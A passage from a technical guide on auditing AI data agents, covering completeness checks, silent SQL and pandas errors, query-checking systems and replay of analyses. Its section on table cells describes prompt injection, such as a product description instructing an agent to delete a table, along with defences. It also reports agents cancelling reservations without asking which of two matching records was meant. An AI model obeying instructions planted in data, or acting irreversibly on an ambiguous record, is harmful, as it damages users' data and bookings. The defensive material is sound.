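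The comparison figures have to come from a point before the loss. Suppose the company copies payments from its billing system into the database that the agent queries. The agent could end up with the same three rows in three ways:

| Check | The tool returns only three rows | The copying stopped after P3 | The copy predates P4 and P5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation flag | detects it | misses it | misses it |
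| Row count from the agent's database | detects it | misses it | misses it |
| Row count from the billing system | detects it | detects it | detects it |
| Control total from the billing system | detects it | detects it | detects it |
| Date of the last copy | misses it | misses it | detects it |

New payments keep arriving in the billing system, so its figures will soon differ from those of even a perfect copy. The company should compute them as of the time it made the copy. It should also use the copy's date to decide whether the data is recent enough. Last night's copy may be fine for a question about last quarter but useless for one about this morning. Sharma (2026), in *Your AI Agent Inherits Every Shortcut in Your Data Platform*, warns that an agent can turn stale data into a confident answer without triggering an alert. The answer should therefore include the date of the data.

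Descriptions of the data can also be out of date. In Tao and Yin's tests, outdated descriptions of columns and sources reduced average success to 65%. Row counts and control totals wouldn't reveal that a column's meaning had changed, so a data dictionary needs its own date.

### Acting on a warning

Printing a warning for the model may not be enough. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to carry out irreversible actions, such as cancelling the flight reservation of a named person, when two records matched the name. They varied how much the search tool revealed, and recorded how often each agent acted without first asking which record the user meant:

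| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record and a note that others might match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked about it separately, but many of them acted anyway. The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always looked up the second record after seeing the count, but they also went ahead when the tool's output gave no sign of another record. Adding up payments is a different task, but the result suggests that even a careful model needs the tool's output to show when data is missing.

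Clear wording in tool outputs also helps agents describe their results. When Jeffries's tool outputs disclosed that a list was incomplete, the share of answers with an unsupported claim about the total fell from 62% to zero. These outputs also included instructions for handling the gap, so the disclosure may not explain the whole drop. Jeffries recommends that each tool state what it searched, whether it cut the results, which values are estimates, and what kind of record each identifier refers to. Labelling identifiers barely helped, however. Agents asked for the number of a page scan still gave a document's number in most cases, so software should check identifiers instead.

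Builders can look for misleading tool outputs before an audit. Jeffries had coding agents compare the text that each tool prints with what its code does. In Hermes, an open-source agent system, this comparison exposed a file search that cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

When a count or control total doesn't match, it is safest for the software to withhold the answer. The agent can then fetch the remaining rows or report that the data is incomplete. The execution record should include both of the figures compared, so that an auditor can see that the check took place.

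### Instructions inside table cells

A complete and current table can still mislead an agent if a cell contains text that the model treats as an instruction. Many tables include text written by outsiders, such as product descriptions or customers' comments. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, give the example of a merchant who puts an instruction to delete a table in a product description. An agent asked only to summarize the products might obey it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads.

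Databases have long faced a similar problem with SQL injection, where user input contains SQL code. Programmers can prevent it because SQL has a fixed grammar, which lets software mark input as plain data. Summers and colleagues point out that language models have no such clear boundary between instructions and data. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six data agents, two of them commercial, and none blocked every attack. The paper recommends tracking the source and trust level of each piece of evidence, so the agent has an explicit rule for resolving conflicts.

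Another defence is to keep the model from seeing the data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an SQL agent in which the model writes the query and the analysis code, and ordinary software runs them without showing the model any rows. To answer the manager's question, software could insert the region and the figure into a prepared sentence. Text in the database then can't influence the model, although a malicious question from a user still can.

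This goes further than planning before seeing values, because the model doesn't see the result afterwards either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can then no longer judge whether the data is sufficient. For example, it couldn't notice South's suspicious zero, so automatic completeness checks become more important. They also recommend running Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs, and using the database's own access rights. A data agent that only answers questions can use a read-only account. Asking the user to approve every step would be impractical, since one question can involve many queries.

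The database can also filter out untrusted rows. In a simple policy from Summers and colleagues, every row has a "sanitized" mark, which is false until someone checks the row. The system rewrites each query so that the database drops any result row that depends on an unchecked row, so the rule doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, tested a later version on five database systems and found almost no slowdown.

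A filter that drops rows can make the data incomplete. If nobody has checked P4, the database removes South from the manager's result, and North ranks first with 150. The policy language can also stop the whole query with an error, which is safer for totals and rankings. *Environment Steering* (2026) adds another option, in which the system tells the agent which rule it violated and lets it try again.

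## Checking that the program answers the question asked

Suppose the agent has all five payments, and the database runs this query exactly as recorded:

```sql
SELECT c.region, SUM(p.amount) AS revenue
FROM customers AS c
JOIN payments AS p ON p.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.account_type <> 'trial'
GROUP BY c.region
ORDER BY revenue DESC;
```

The query returns total revenue of 300 for North and 240 for South, so the agent answers North. But the manager asked for revenue per customer, which is 150 in North and 240 in South. This is a silent error, meaning the program finishes without a warning and returns a plausible but wrong result. The data is complete, the answer matches the result, and a replay gives the same figures. Software can catch this mistake by comparing the query with the execution contract, which specifies revenue divided by the number of customers. If the agent also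 wrote total revenue into the contract, a person has to compare the contract with the question.

Most wrong queries run without an error. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined 667 mistakes made by CodeS, a model that writes SQL, on BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions about databases. In 658 of them, the query was valid SQL with the wrong meaning. Many such errors follow familiar patterns, and a short check can find them.

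### Join fan-out

Join fan-out is the duplication of rows when a join matches one row to several. Suppose the agent adds the contacts table to the correct query, perhaps because it expects to need the customers' names:

```sql
SELECT c.region,
       COALESCE(SUM(p.amount), 0) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
         AS revenue_per_customer
FROM customers AS c
LEFT JOIN payments AS p ON p.customer_id = c.customer_id
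LEFT JOIN contacts AS k ON k.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.account_type <> 'trial'
GROUP BY c.region
ORDER BY revenue_per_customer DESC;
```

Customer 1 has three contacts, so each of the customer's two payments appears three times, and their total rises from 200 to 600. This brings North's total to 700, or 350 for each of its two customers. South's only customer has one contact, so South's average stays at 240, below North's. The DISTINCT in the denominator keeps the customer count correct, but the sum still includes the repeated payments.

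Running the same joins and filter without the grouping exposes the duplication:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(p.payment_id) AS payment_rows,
       COUNT(DISTINCT p.payment_id) AS payments
FROM customers AS c
LEFT JOIN payments AS p ON p.customer_id = c.customer_id
LEFT JOIN contacts AS k ON k.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.account_type <> 'trial';
```

The query returns 8 and 4, but the two numbers should be equal. If the agent tries to repair the error with SUM(DISTINCT p.amount), the query merges North's three payments of 100 into one and gives 100 / 2 = 50, which is still wrong. The safe repair is to drop the contacts table or, if the question needs that table, to add up the payments per customer before joining anything else.

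Tests on small data often miss fan-out. If a developer tried the query on customers 2 and 3 only, every figure would be right, because each of them has one contact. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) describes a check that reads no data. The grain of a table is what one row represents. In payments, a row is one payment, but after the join with contacts, it is one combination of a payment and a contact. An algorithm works out the grain after each step from the tables' declared keys and compares it with the grain the designer intended. The comparison has to include the joined rows, because the final result has one row per region with or without fan-out. The method depends on correct declarations, and it can only flag joins that might lose rows, because actual losses depend on the data.

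Fan-out also happens in ordinary business reports. *A Decade of Systems for Human Data Interaction* (2025) gives the example of advertising data, where joining users to the ads they saw repeats each user's figures once per ad.

When a query has several joins and filters, running it one clause at a time helps locate the fault. *EXPO-SQL* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train models, comparing each step's effect with the difference between the wrong result and the reference result. An auditor has no reference result for a new question, but the row counts after each step are still informative. The correct query has five rows after its join and four after its filter, while the query with contacts has nine and eight.

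### Other silent errors in SQL

The table applies six more errors to the manager's data, with small changes where the original five payments wouldn't expose them.

| Error | Code | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | `AVG(p.amount)` | North gets 100, its average per payment. South still wins. | Count each region's customers separately and recompute the figure. |
| Mismatched text | `WHERE c.region = 'south'` | The result is empty, because the column contains 'South'. | Look up every text value in its column. |
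| Missing value in a filter | `WHERE c.account_type <> 'trial'` | If customer 3's account type is null, South disappears. | Count the nulls in every filtered column. |
| Missing value in a ranking | `ORDER BY SUM(p.amount) DESC` | In PostgreSQL, a region with no payments comes first. | Look for nulls in the result. |
| Date boundary | `paid_at BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'` | If `paid_at` includes the time, the filter drops payments made during 30 September. | Count the rows again with `paid_at >= '2026-07-01' AND paid_at < '2026-10-01'`. |
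| Tie | `LIMIT 1` | If both regions had 150, the query would return only one of them. | Fetch every row that shares the top value. |

The wrong denominator is easy to overlook because the answer is still correct with this data. If customer 3 had paid the 240 in three instalments of 80, AVG(p.amount) would return 80 for South and wrongly put North first.

Recent models still make several of these mistakes. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) stored the same social media data in ten differently organized databases and asked four models the same 15 questions about each. One question asked which streamers had hosted the most live streams. In one database, Gemini's query ranked a null first, with 2,000 streams, because the table also held other live content that had no host. Another question asked how many clips came from each live stream. One of Claude's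 queries left out every stream without clips, and another counted about 2,000 extra records because it didn't filter by content type.

DeepSeek grouped at the wrong level. The question asked for subscribers who follow a creator with more than one channel, but the query added up the channels of all the creators each subscriber followed. Someone who followed two creators with one channel each would appear in the result. A check for duplicate rows wouldn't catch this, since the mistake is in the condition the query applies to each group.

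Mismatched text can produce either an empty result or a normal-looking one. Kanchinadam and colleagues report filters for "clip" where the data contained "Clip". *SafeQL* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a system that treats an empty result as an error and tries to repair the query, but notes that an empty result can be correct. For example, if the manager asked for payments from trial accounts in North, each condition would match some customers, but no customer would meet both. The same pattern can indicate a mistake. *SDE-SQL* (2025) attributes some failures to queries that apply one condition to two similar columns, so that no row satisfies both. Checking whether each value exists won't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to read the conditions together.

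The software should also check that excluded values appear in the table, since a filter that excludes 'Trial' removes nobody if the table uses 'trial'. A date filter can fail in the same way. One example in *NL2SQL-BUGs* compares a start date with '01/01/23' in a database that uses the format 2023-01-01. If the database stores dates as text, every date that begins with a 2 sorts after that value, and the filter keeps them all.

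A builder can test the checks by planting errors in correct queries. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) shifts the year in a filter by one, swaps SUM with AVG or COUNT with COUNT DISTINCT, and joins tables on columns that have too few values in common. A builder can plant the same errors in the manager's query and see which ones the checks miss.

### Silent errors in Python tables

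An agent that works in Python usually handles tables with the pandas library, whose merge function does the work of a join. Suppose the customers file lists customer 1 twice by mistake:

```python
joined = payments.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
```

Each of customer 1's payments now appears twice, and North's total rises to 500. Dividing by two distinct customers gives 250, so North wins. The merge function has an option that stops the program when a customer number occurs more than once in the customers table:

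```python
joined = payments.merge(customers, on="customer_id",
                        validate="many_to_one")
```

Duplicates within a single table need their own check. *TrustDABench* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 added up a ledger of range hoods. Researchers had inserted a second row for one model and range of barcodes, with a quantity of 25 instead of 43. The correct total was 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row was valid, but the agent counted both and reported 1,176. Removing identical rows wouldn't have helped, because the quantities differed. The program has to look for repeated values in the columns that identify an item, and then someone has to decide which row is right.

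Missing values cause trouble because pandas usually skips them. Suppose South gains a fifth customer, with a paid account but no payments. The agent has a table `revenue` with one total for each customer who paid:

```python
per_customer = paid.merge(revenue, on="customer_id", how="left")
average = per_customer.groupby("region")["revenue"].mean()
```

The new customer's revenue is missing, so `mean()` leaves that customer out and returns 240 for South. The correct figure is 240 / 2 = 120, which puts North first. Comparing `count()` with `size()` would reveal the omission, because `count()` skips missing values and returns 1 for South, while `size()` counts all rows and returns 2. Replacing missing revenue with zero before averaging fixes this case, but it would be wrong if the customer's payment data had not arrived. By default, `groupby` also drops every row whose region is missing.

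A wrong data type can create missing values. If a file contains "240 USD" for payment P4, the whole column may load as text. Agents often convert such columns like this:

```python
amount = pd.to_numeric(payments["amount"], errors="coerce")
```

The option `errors="coerce"` turns anything that isn't a number into a missing value. The later sum ignores it, and South drops to 0. A line after the conversion can catch this:

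```python
assert amount.isna().sum() == payments["amount"].isna().sum()
```

The program stops if the conversion creates any new missing values. Without the conversion, pandas would join North's three amounts into the text "100100100", and the later division would fail with a visible error.

In agents that first fetch data with SQL, the Python step often fails. Yang and colleagues found that it failed on 21.4% of all questions when their agent used Claude 4.5 Opus, more than any other step. However, that figure includes programs that crashed.

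### How common the errors are

Findings differ on which errors are most common in wrong queries. In *UniQL* (2026), wrong values and filters accounted for 44.7% of the failures in T-SQL, Microsoft's version of SQL. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a study of Oracle databases, 174 queries ran but gave wrong results. An estimated 60–70% of these were missing grouping columns or aggregated at the wrong level, while 15–20% had a wrong join and 15–20% had a wrong filter.

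The studies use different databases, models and categories, and the shares change as models improve, so they aren't a reliable guide to any particular system. In *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), which examined a sample of 85 questions, every model had trouble choosing the right filters and the right tables or columns, while errors in aggregation mostly distinguished weak models from strong ones. A builder should classify their own agent's errors before deciding which checks to write first. The list of categories can be short, since *ZAS-SQL* (2026) grouped 1,725 failures by DeepSeek-V3 into 20 patterns, including unnecessary joins, and the ten most common patterns covered 81% of the failures.

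Kanchinadam and colleagues measured errors without reference queries. Their ten databases held the same facts, so a model's answers to a question should have agreed across all of them. For the social media data, the average agreement between two databases was 81.6% for Gemini, 67.8% for Claude, 43.6% for GPT and 33.9% for DeepSeek. For a retail dataset with clearer questions and some newer models, the averages were 88.7%, 82.2%, 69.3% and 47.4%, in the same order. Many of the social media questions asked for a top 50, so ties for the last place may explain some of the disagreement. But agreement doesn't prove an answer is right, since a model can misread a question the same way every time.

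### SQLens: combining weak warnings

Most of the checks above raise false alarms. An extra join may be harmless, and an empty result may be correct. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that combines 14 such warnings, called signals. Nine come from the database and five from a language model.

In one of their examples, the question is how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The query returned 0, but the right answer was 26. The query searched for 'jesenik' without a capital letter and for 'Female' where the data contained 'F'. Correcting both values would still give 23, because the query also matched client numbers with account numbers. Unlike the zero, 23 would not look suspicious. Unrelated columns of whole numbers can have many values in common, so a wrong join between them may return a plausible number of rows.

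The table lists the signals and their results on queries from MAC-SQL, one of four systems in the tests. Precision is the share of flagged queries that were wrong. The last column shows how many of the 601 wrong queries each signal flagged.

| Signal | What triggers it | Precision | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From the database* | | | |
| Abnormal result | The result is empty or has a column of only zeros or nulls. | 100% | 40 |
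| Empty predicate | One condition matches no rows on its own. | 75.8% | 47 |
| Incorrect filter in subquery | The query compares a column with a single value, but the subquery returns several. | 76.0% | 19 |
| Incorrect GROUP BY | The query groups rows without an aggregate. | 66.7% | 18 |
| Incorrect join predicate | The joined columns aren't linked by the tables' keys. | 92.9% | 13 |
| Suboptimal join tree | The query joins more tables than it needs. | 62.2% | 61 |
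| Table similarity | Another table has the same columns. | 67.3% | 35 |
| Unnecessary subquery | The query has more than three subqueries. | 62.8% | 61 |
| Value ambiguity | A value also occurs in another column that seems closer to the question. | 58.5% | 31 |
| *From the model* | | | |
| Column ambiguity | A similar column could also answer the question. | 75.0% | 21 |
| Evidence violation | The query contradicts the question or the notes supplied with it. | 87.1% | 27 |
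| Insufficient evidence | The question and notes don't explain a term. | 62.1% | 18 |
| Question-clause linking | The model isn't confident about part of the query. | 60.7% | 34 |
| Self-check | The model considers the whole query wrong. | 65.3% | 47 |

About 40% of MAC-SQL's queries were wrong, so flagging queries at random would have a precision of about 40%. Several signals are only modestly more precise. The most precise one, the abnormal result, caught 40 of the 601 wrong queries. The unnecessary-join signal fires often. *Reward Blindness* (2026) calculates from the published counts that it flagged between 5.1% and 11.9% of all queries, depending on the system.

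For the manager's question, this signal would flag the join with contacts, because the query uses no column from that table except to join it. But none of the database signals would flag the query for total revenue, because it joins the right tables on the right columns and returns two ordinary numbers. Only the signals from the model could catch it.

SQLens combines the signals by having each one vote that the query is wrong if it finds a problem and abstain otherwise. Three more rules vote that the query is correct: one when none of the 14 signals finds a problem, one when none of the database signals does, and one when none of the model signals does. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each signal and rule is from how they agree with one another, without needing any correct answers. It gives every query a probability of being right, and SQLens trains a classifier on these probabilities.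 Gong and colleagues call this approach weak supervision.

If SQLens finds errors, it asks a language model to pick the most serious one and repair it, then runs the signals again. Finally, the model compares the original query with the revised one and keeps the one that better matches the question. The next table gives the results on BIRD. Recall is the share of wrong queries that the method flagged, and self-evaluation means asking the model whether the query is correct.

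| Source of the queries | SQLens precision | SQLens recall | Self-evaluation recall | Queries fixed / broken | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 58.1% | 48.7% | 10.0% | 66 / 16 | 59.1% → 62.5% |
| DIN-SQL | 81.6% | 76.4% | 43.0% | 303 / 20 | 39.5% → 60.0% |
| MAC-SQL | 63.3% | 45.1% | 7.8% | 78 / 18 | 60.0% → 64.0% |
| CHESS | 52.5% | 44.7% | 15.7% | 40 / 12 | 67.9% → 69.7% |

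SQLens finds far more errors than self-evaluation, but it still misses more than half of them for three of the four systems. Nearly half of its warnings about queries from CHESS, the most accurate system, are false. DIN-SQL probably gained so much because many of its errors were obvious: the empty-predicate signal alone caught 391 of them with 96% precision. Even without any signals, asking the model to debug DIN-SQL's queries raised accuracy to 54.6%. The same method fixed 22 queries from the basic prompt and broke 21.

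All of these tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model now. A stronger model would presumably make fewer of the simple errors that the database signals detect, and the remaining errors may be harder to catch. SQLens takes about five model calls and up to 30 seconds per query, so Gong and colleagues recommend it for checking queries in the background. An auditor could use the signals to decide which queries to read first, without letting software rewrite them.

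### PV-SQL: looking up values and checking keywords

*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that tries to prevent errors while the agent is writing the query. The agent first runs up to five small queries, called probes, to see what the data looks like. For a question about late orders from California, the probes show that the database stores the state as 'CA' and that an order is late if its shipping date is after the required date. The agent needed an average of 2.65 probes per question.

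The system then searches the question for keywords and checks that the query contains a matching piece of SQL. It has ten types of rule, including these:

| Words in the question | Required in the query |
|---|---|
| "unique", "different" | DISTINCT or GROUP BY |
| "top 3" | ORDER BY with LIMIT 3 |
| "how many" | COUNT |
| "percentage", "ratio" | a division |
| "highest", "largest" | MAX, or ORDER BY with LIMIT 1 |
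| "more than", "at least" | a comparison such as > or >= |

If something is missing, the software describes the problem to the model, which can revise the query up to five times.

With GPT-4o, PV-SQL answered 65.1% of BIRD's questions correctly, compared with 60.4% for the best of seven other methods. Accuracy was 62.1% without the probes and 61.8% without the repairs. When a language model did the checking instead of the rules, accuracy fell to 59.1% and the system took about twice as long. The simple rules did better here because they rarely flagged a correct query. The benchmark's reference queries satisfied 99.4% of the requirements that the rules extracted.

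That figure doesn't measure how many requirements the rules miss. The manager's question contains only one of the published keywords, "highest", and no rule covers "per customer" or "excluding". A query that ranked the regions by total revenue and added LIMIT 1 would pass. The correct query would fail because it has no limit and returns both regions. The system would then push the model to add LIMIT 1, which would hide a tie.

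Tian and Zhang also tested whether better rules would help, and by how much. They gave the system requirements taken from the reference queries for the questions it had got wrong, then reran the repair step. This corrected 15.7% of the failures, so most of the remaining errors need something other than more rules of the same kinds.

GPT-4o classified six models' failures by cause, and agreed with a person on 88 of 100 cases. It attributed 41.3% to misunderstanding the database, 24.8% to misunderstanding the question, and 33.9% to failing to turn a correct understanding into SQL. PV-SQL reduced misunderstandings of the database by 42%, errors in writing the SQL by 19%, and misunderstandings of the question by only 6%. Looking at the data doesn't clarify an ambiguous question the way it clarifies how a value is stored, such as 'CA' for California.

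### When the question has several meanings

A rule can often find the place where a choice matters, but someone who knows the business has to make the choice:

| What a rule can detect | What the user or the company has to decide |
|---|---|
| The date filter drops part of the last day. | Does "quarter" mean the calendar quarter or the fiscal one? |
| A customer has no account type. | Is this customer on a trial? |
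| Two regions share first place. | Should the answer name both? |
| The table has columns for gross and net sales. | Which one counts as revenue? |
| The denominator differs from the contract. | Which customers are active? |

Suppose again that customer 2 pays another 200 in October. The other payments all date from August and September, and the manager asks about the third quarter. Two queries without technical errors can give different answers. A query for the calendar quarter leaves out the new payment, and South comes first with 240. If the company's third fiscal quarter runs from August to October, a query for that quarter includes the payment, and North comes first with 250.

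How the company defines "active" can matter just as much. Suppose the manager asks for revenue per active customer, and customer 2 hasn't logged in for two months. If anyone who paid this quarter is active, North has two active customers and revenue of 150 per active customer. If only recent users are active, North has one. Dividing all of North's revenue by one customer gives 300, which puts North first, but counting only customer 1's payments gives 200, which doesn't. The company therefore has to define the whole measure, including which payments to count.

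A fixed definition turns such a decision into something software can check. If the customers table has a column for the last login, the company can store its definition as a view, a named query that other queries can read like a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW active_customers AS
SELECT customer_id, region
FROM customers
WHERE last_login >= DATE '2026-09-01';
```

A rule can then reject any query about active customers that doesn't use the view. The date in the view has to move forward each quarter, and the company should keep the old versions of the view. If the view used the current date instead, a replay next month could return a different answer from the same snapshot.

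*TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) describes a system that learns definitions like these from an agent's past errors and stores them as hints attached to phrases in the question. For example, one hint for an online shop's data is to identify customers by `user_pseudo_id`, not `user_id`. A phrase can have several competing hints. "Top product" might mean a single product to one user and every product tied for first place to another. TAHOE ranks the alternatives by how recent they are and how well they have worked, and it can restrict a hint to one database or one user.

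With GPT-5.5, the hints raised the share of correct answers from 62.0% to 79.4%, but this test used the same 113 questions from which TAHOE had learned the hints. On new questions, hints about SQL syntax still helped a lot. Hints about meaning helped less; a definition is useful only for questions that it covers. Chen and colleagues haven't yet tested how TAHOE learns from users' feedback after deployment.

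Definitions can also go out of date or differ between departments. If finance subtracts refunds and sales doesn't, a single stored definition gives one of them the wrong figure every time. Ranking definitions by past success doesn't solve this when the person asking has an unusual purpose. The final answer should therefore state the definition used, for example "per customer with a paid account, before refunds", so that the manager can object.

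The agent can also ask the user to clarify an unclear question. Even benchmarks contain such questions. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had a model classify answers that a strict automatic test had rejected. The model found an error in meaning in only 35% of them and attributed most of the others to underspecified questions, artificial test data or suspected faults in the reference queries. Tian and Zhang describe earlier systems that ask users for clarification as effective but dependent on a person being available.

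An agent also has to notice that a question is unclear before it can ask about it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, agents acted on one matching record without checking for others, which suggests that even careful models often won't notice unless a tool's output reveals the alternative. SQLens's signal for similar columns could prompt an agent to ask whether the manager means gross or net sales. But only half of the signal's warnings for CHESS's queries pointed to a wrong query, so asking every time would soon annoy the manager. The signal also wouldn't help distinguish fiscal quarters from calendar quarters, since both use the same date column.

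The manager may not know the answer either. Someone in sales might choose the calendar quarter without realizing that the board's report uses the fiscal one. In the execution contract, the software should record the question, the reply and the name of the person who replied, so that an auditor can tell a user's decision from the agent's assumption.

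## Running the analysis again and testing other defensible choices

Even when everyone agrees on what the manager's question means, the recorded query might not return 240 for South when someone runs it again, or another reasonable analysis might put North first. A replay tests whether the query gives the same result, but finding out whether the answer depends on a debatable choice requires running different analyses.

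### Replaying the recorded program

1. **Restore the snapshot.** Load the saved tables into an empty database and compare the row counts and control totals with the recorded ones. For payments, these are 5 rows and a total of 560.
2. **Restore the environment.** Use the same versions of the database, Python and the libraries, with the same settings, including the time zone.
3. **Start clean.** Open a new database session and a new Python process, so that no temporary tables or variables remain from earlier work.
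4. **Run the recorded program.** Copy it from the execution record, not from the model's message, and run every step in the recorded order.
5. **Compare the results.** Text and counts should match exactly. Decimal numbers may differ by a small tolerance, which the auditor sets before the replay.

In pandas, the comparison could look like this:

```python
def compare(recorded, replayed, key):
    a = recorded.sort_values(key).reset_index(drop=True)
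    b = replayed.sort_values(key).reset_index(drop=True)
    pd.testing.assert_frame_equal(a, b, rtol=1e-9, atol=0)
```

The function stops with an error if two numbers differ by more than about one part in a billion. If the auditor leaves out `rtol`, pandas allows one part in 100,000, which would hide a difference of 500 in a revenue of 50 million. Sorting by region makes the comparison ignore row order, so the auditor should also check that the replay puts the same region first. If the top two figures are closer together than the tolerance, reporting a tie is safer.

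### Why a replay can differ

The table assumes that P1 and P4 date from August, and P2 and P3 from late September.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed data | Someone corrects P4 from 240 to 140, and North now leads with 150. | Run the query on the snapshot. |
| Current date | `paid_at >= CURRENT_DATE - 90` keeps every payment on 1 October but drops P1 and P4 on 15 December. | Save the date as a parameter. |
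| LIMIT without an order | `SELECT * FROM payments LIMIT 3` can return any three payments. | Add `ORDER BY payment_id`. |
| Ties | `ORDER BY amount DESC LIMIT 2` returns P4 and any one of P1, P2 and P3. | Add `payment_id` as a second sort column. |
| Random sampling | `payments.sample(3)` picks different rows each time. | Set a seed, such as `random_state=7`, and fix the row order. |
| Floating-point sums | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. | Use an exact decimal type or a tolerance. |
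| Leftover variables | A notebook still uses a table from a deleted cell. | Run all the cells in order in a new process. |

A seed alone isn't enough to reproduce a sample, because pandas picks rows by position. If the database returns the payments in another order, the same seed selects different payments. Floating-point differences appear when a database splits a large sum among several processors and adds the parts in whatever order they finish. These differences change the result's digest, so when two digests differ, the auditor should compare the values before concluding that anything is wrong.

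Leftover variables are a particular risk for agents, which often keep one Python session open for a whole task. Suppose the agent runs this line and later deletes it from the saved program:

```python
customers = customers[customers["account_type"] != "trial"]
```

The filtered table stays in memory, so the session still returns 240 for South. When the saved program runs in a new process, it includes the trial account, so South drops to 130 and North comes first.

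### What a matching replay proves

A match is good evidence that the recorded program produces the recorded result from that snapshot, but not that the program is right. Without the trial filter, the manager's query returns North every time, and the hard-coded query that never reads the payments also matches.

Published research has the same problem. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents recompute the main results of ten papers from a leading management journal, using the original data and code. The agents reproduced all ten papers' results. But in three of the papers, a separate agent that checked the statistical methods rated the choice behind the main result as invalid.

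A mismatch between the rerun and the original answer doesn't prove the original was wrong. If the query breaks ties arbitrarily, both results may be acceptable, and the fault is that the program doesn't specify which one to return.

### Asking the agent again

A replay does not run the model. If someone asks the agent the manager's question again, the model may write a different program. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which agents repeated 50 benchmark tasks under identical conditions. The score changed on 18% of the tasks for a GPT Sol model and on 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. The average score hardly changed, because gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others.

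Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, studied the sources of such differences. They asked six models to combine 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify reappointments, calculate their rate for each organization and year, and fit a regression. They ran 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is). Results differed even at a temperature of zero. The fitted slope varied in size and sign, although the relationship was not statistically significant in most attempts.

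Much of the variation came from how the programs prepared the data. Some left out files or read the years differently. Others sorted tied records differently, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. Programs also differed in whether they kept records with no organization name. An execution contract can specify how to handle all of these before the agent writes any code. The models in this test wrote their code without seeing any results, so agents that can inspect intermediate tables may behave differently.

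### Reproducing an analysis from its written plan

Another test is whether someone else could repeat the analysis from the agent's description of it. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AIRepr*, automated this with a second model:

```
analyst:    task                    → workflow W, program A
inspector:  workflow W, file names  → program B

W is reproducible if A and B return the same result
```

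The workflow is the analyst's written plan. The inspector doesn't see the analyst's code, so it has to rely on this plan. If the plan for the manager's question is only "compare revenue by region", the inspector might calculate totals and name North, which would show that the plan is incomplete.

The researchers tested 15 pairs of analyst and inspector models on 1,032 questions from three benchmarks. An earlier version of the paper, *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, gives detailed results for five analysts, with GPT-4o as the only inspector. A human expert agreed with 98.7% of GPT-4o's verdicts in a sample of 150. The table shows the results on DiscoveryBench, the hardest benchmark, with the models prompted to think step by step. The last column leaves out programs that failed to run.

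| Analyst | Reproducible | Correct if reproducible | Correct if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 61% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 39% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 57% | 31% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Two human experts | 67% | 71% | 58% |

Reproducible analyses were usually more accurate, though the difference was tiny for o3-mini. On another benchmark, QRData, 58% of o3-mini's reproducible answers were correct, compared with 66% of its other answers.

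Zeng and colleagues conclude that better reproducibility directly improves accuracy, but their evidence is weak. Easy questions probably lead to both clear plans and correct answers, which would make reproducibility and accuracy rise together anyway. With the most effective prompt, the analyst tried again after learning that the inspector had failed to reproduce its work. This raised reproducibility by about 12 percentage points on average but accuracy by only 1.5, which could be chance. Accuracy did rise by about 4 points on the questions that the analyst redid. However, a second attempt may help even without the feedback, and the study had no comparison group to test this.

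The check is still useful for finding incomplete plans. When the models could revise their work over several rounds, some wrote later plans that referred back to earlier ones, and Llama's reproducibility on DiscoveryBench fell from 24% to 13%. An agent should therefore write out its final plan in full.

A reproducible plan can also be wrong. With the inspector's feedback, 72% of o3-mini's analyses on DiscoveryBench were reproducible, but only 37% of those were correct. Zeng and colleagues warn that the analyst and inspector can make the same mistake. If the plan for the manager's question omits the trial filter, both programs will return North. The inspector can also miss an ambiguity that doesn't affect the result on the current data. A plan that doesn't specify the type of join would pass on the five payments because every paid account has a payment, so both joins give the same result.

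### Similar steps, different answers

In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) tested how closely agents' steps are connected to their answer, which affects whether an auditor can find errors by comparing the steps of two runs. They ran a team of agents on 32 tasks with attached files, such as spreadsheets, documents and images. They then repeated the tasks after damaging the information extracted from the files, for example by swapping columns or putting symbols into numeric cells. This gave 614 pairs of clean and damaged runs across three models.

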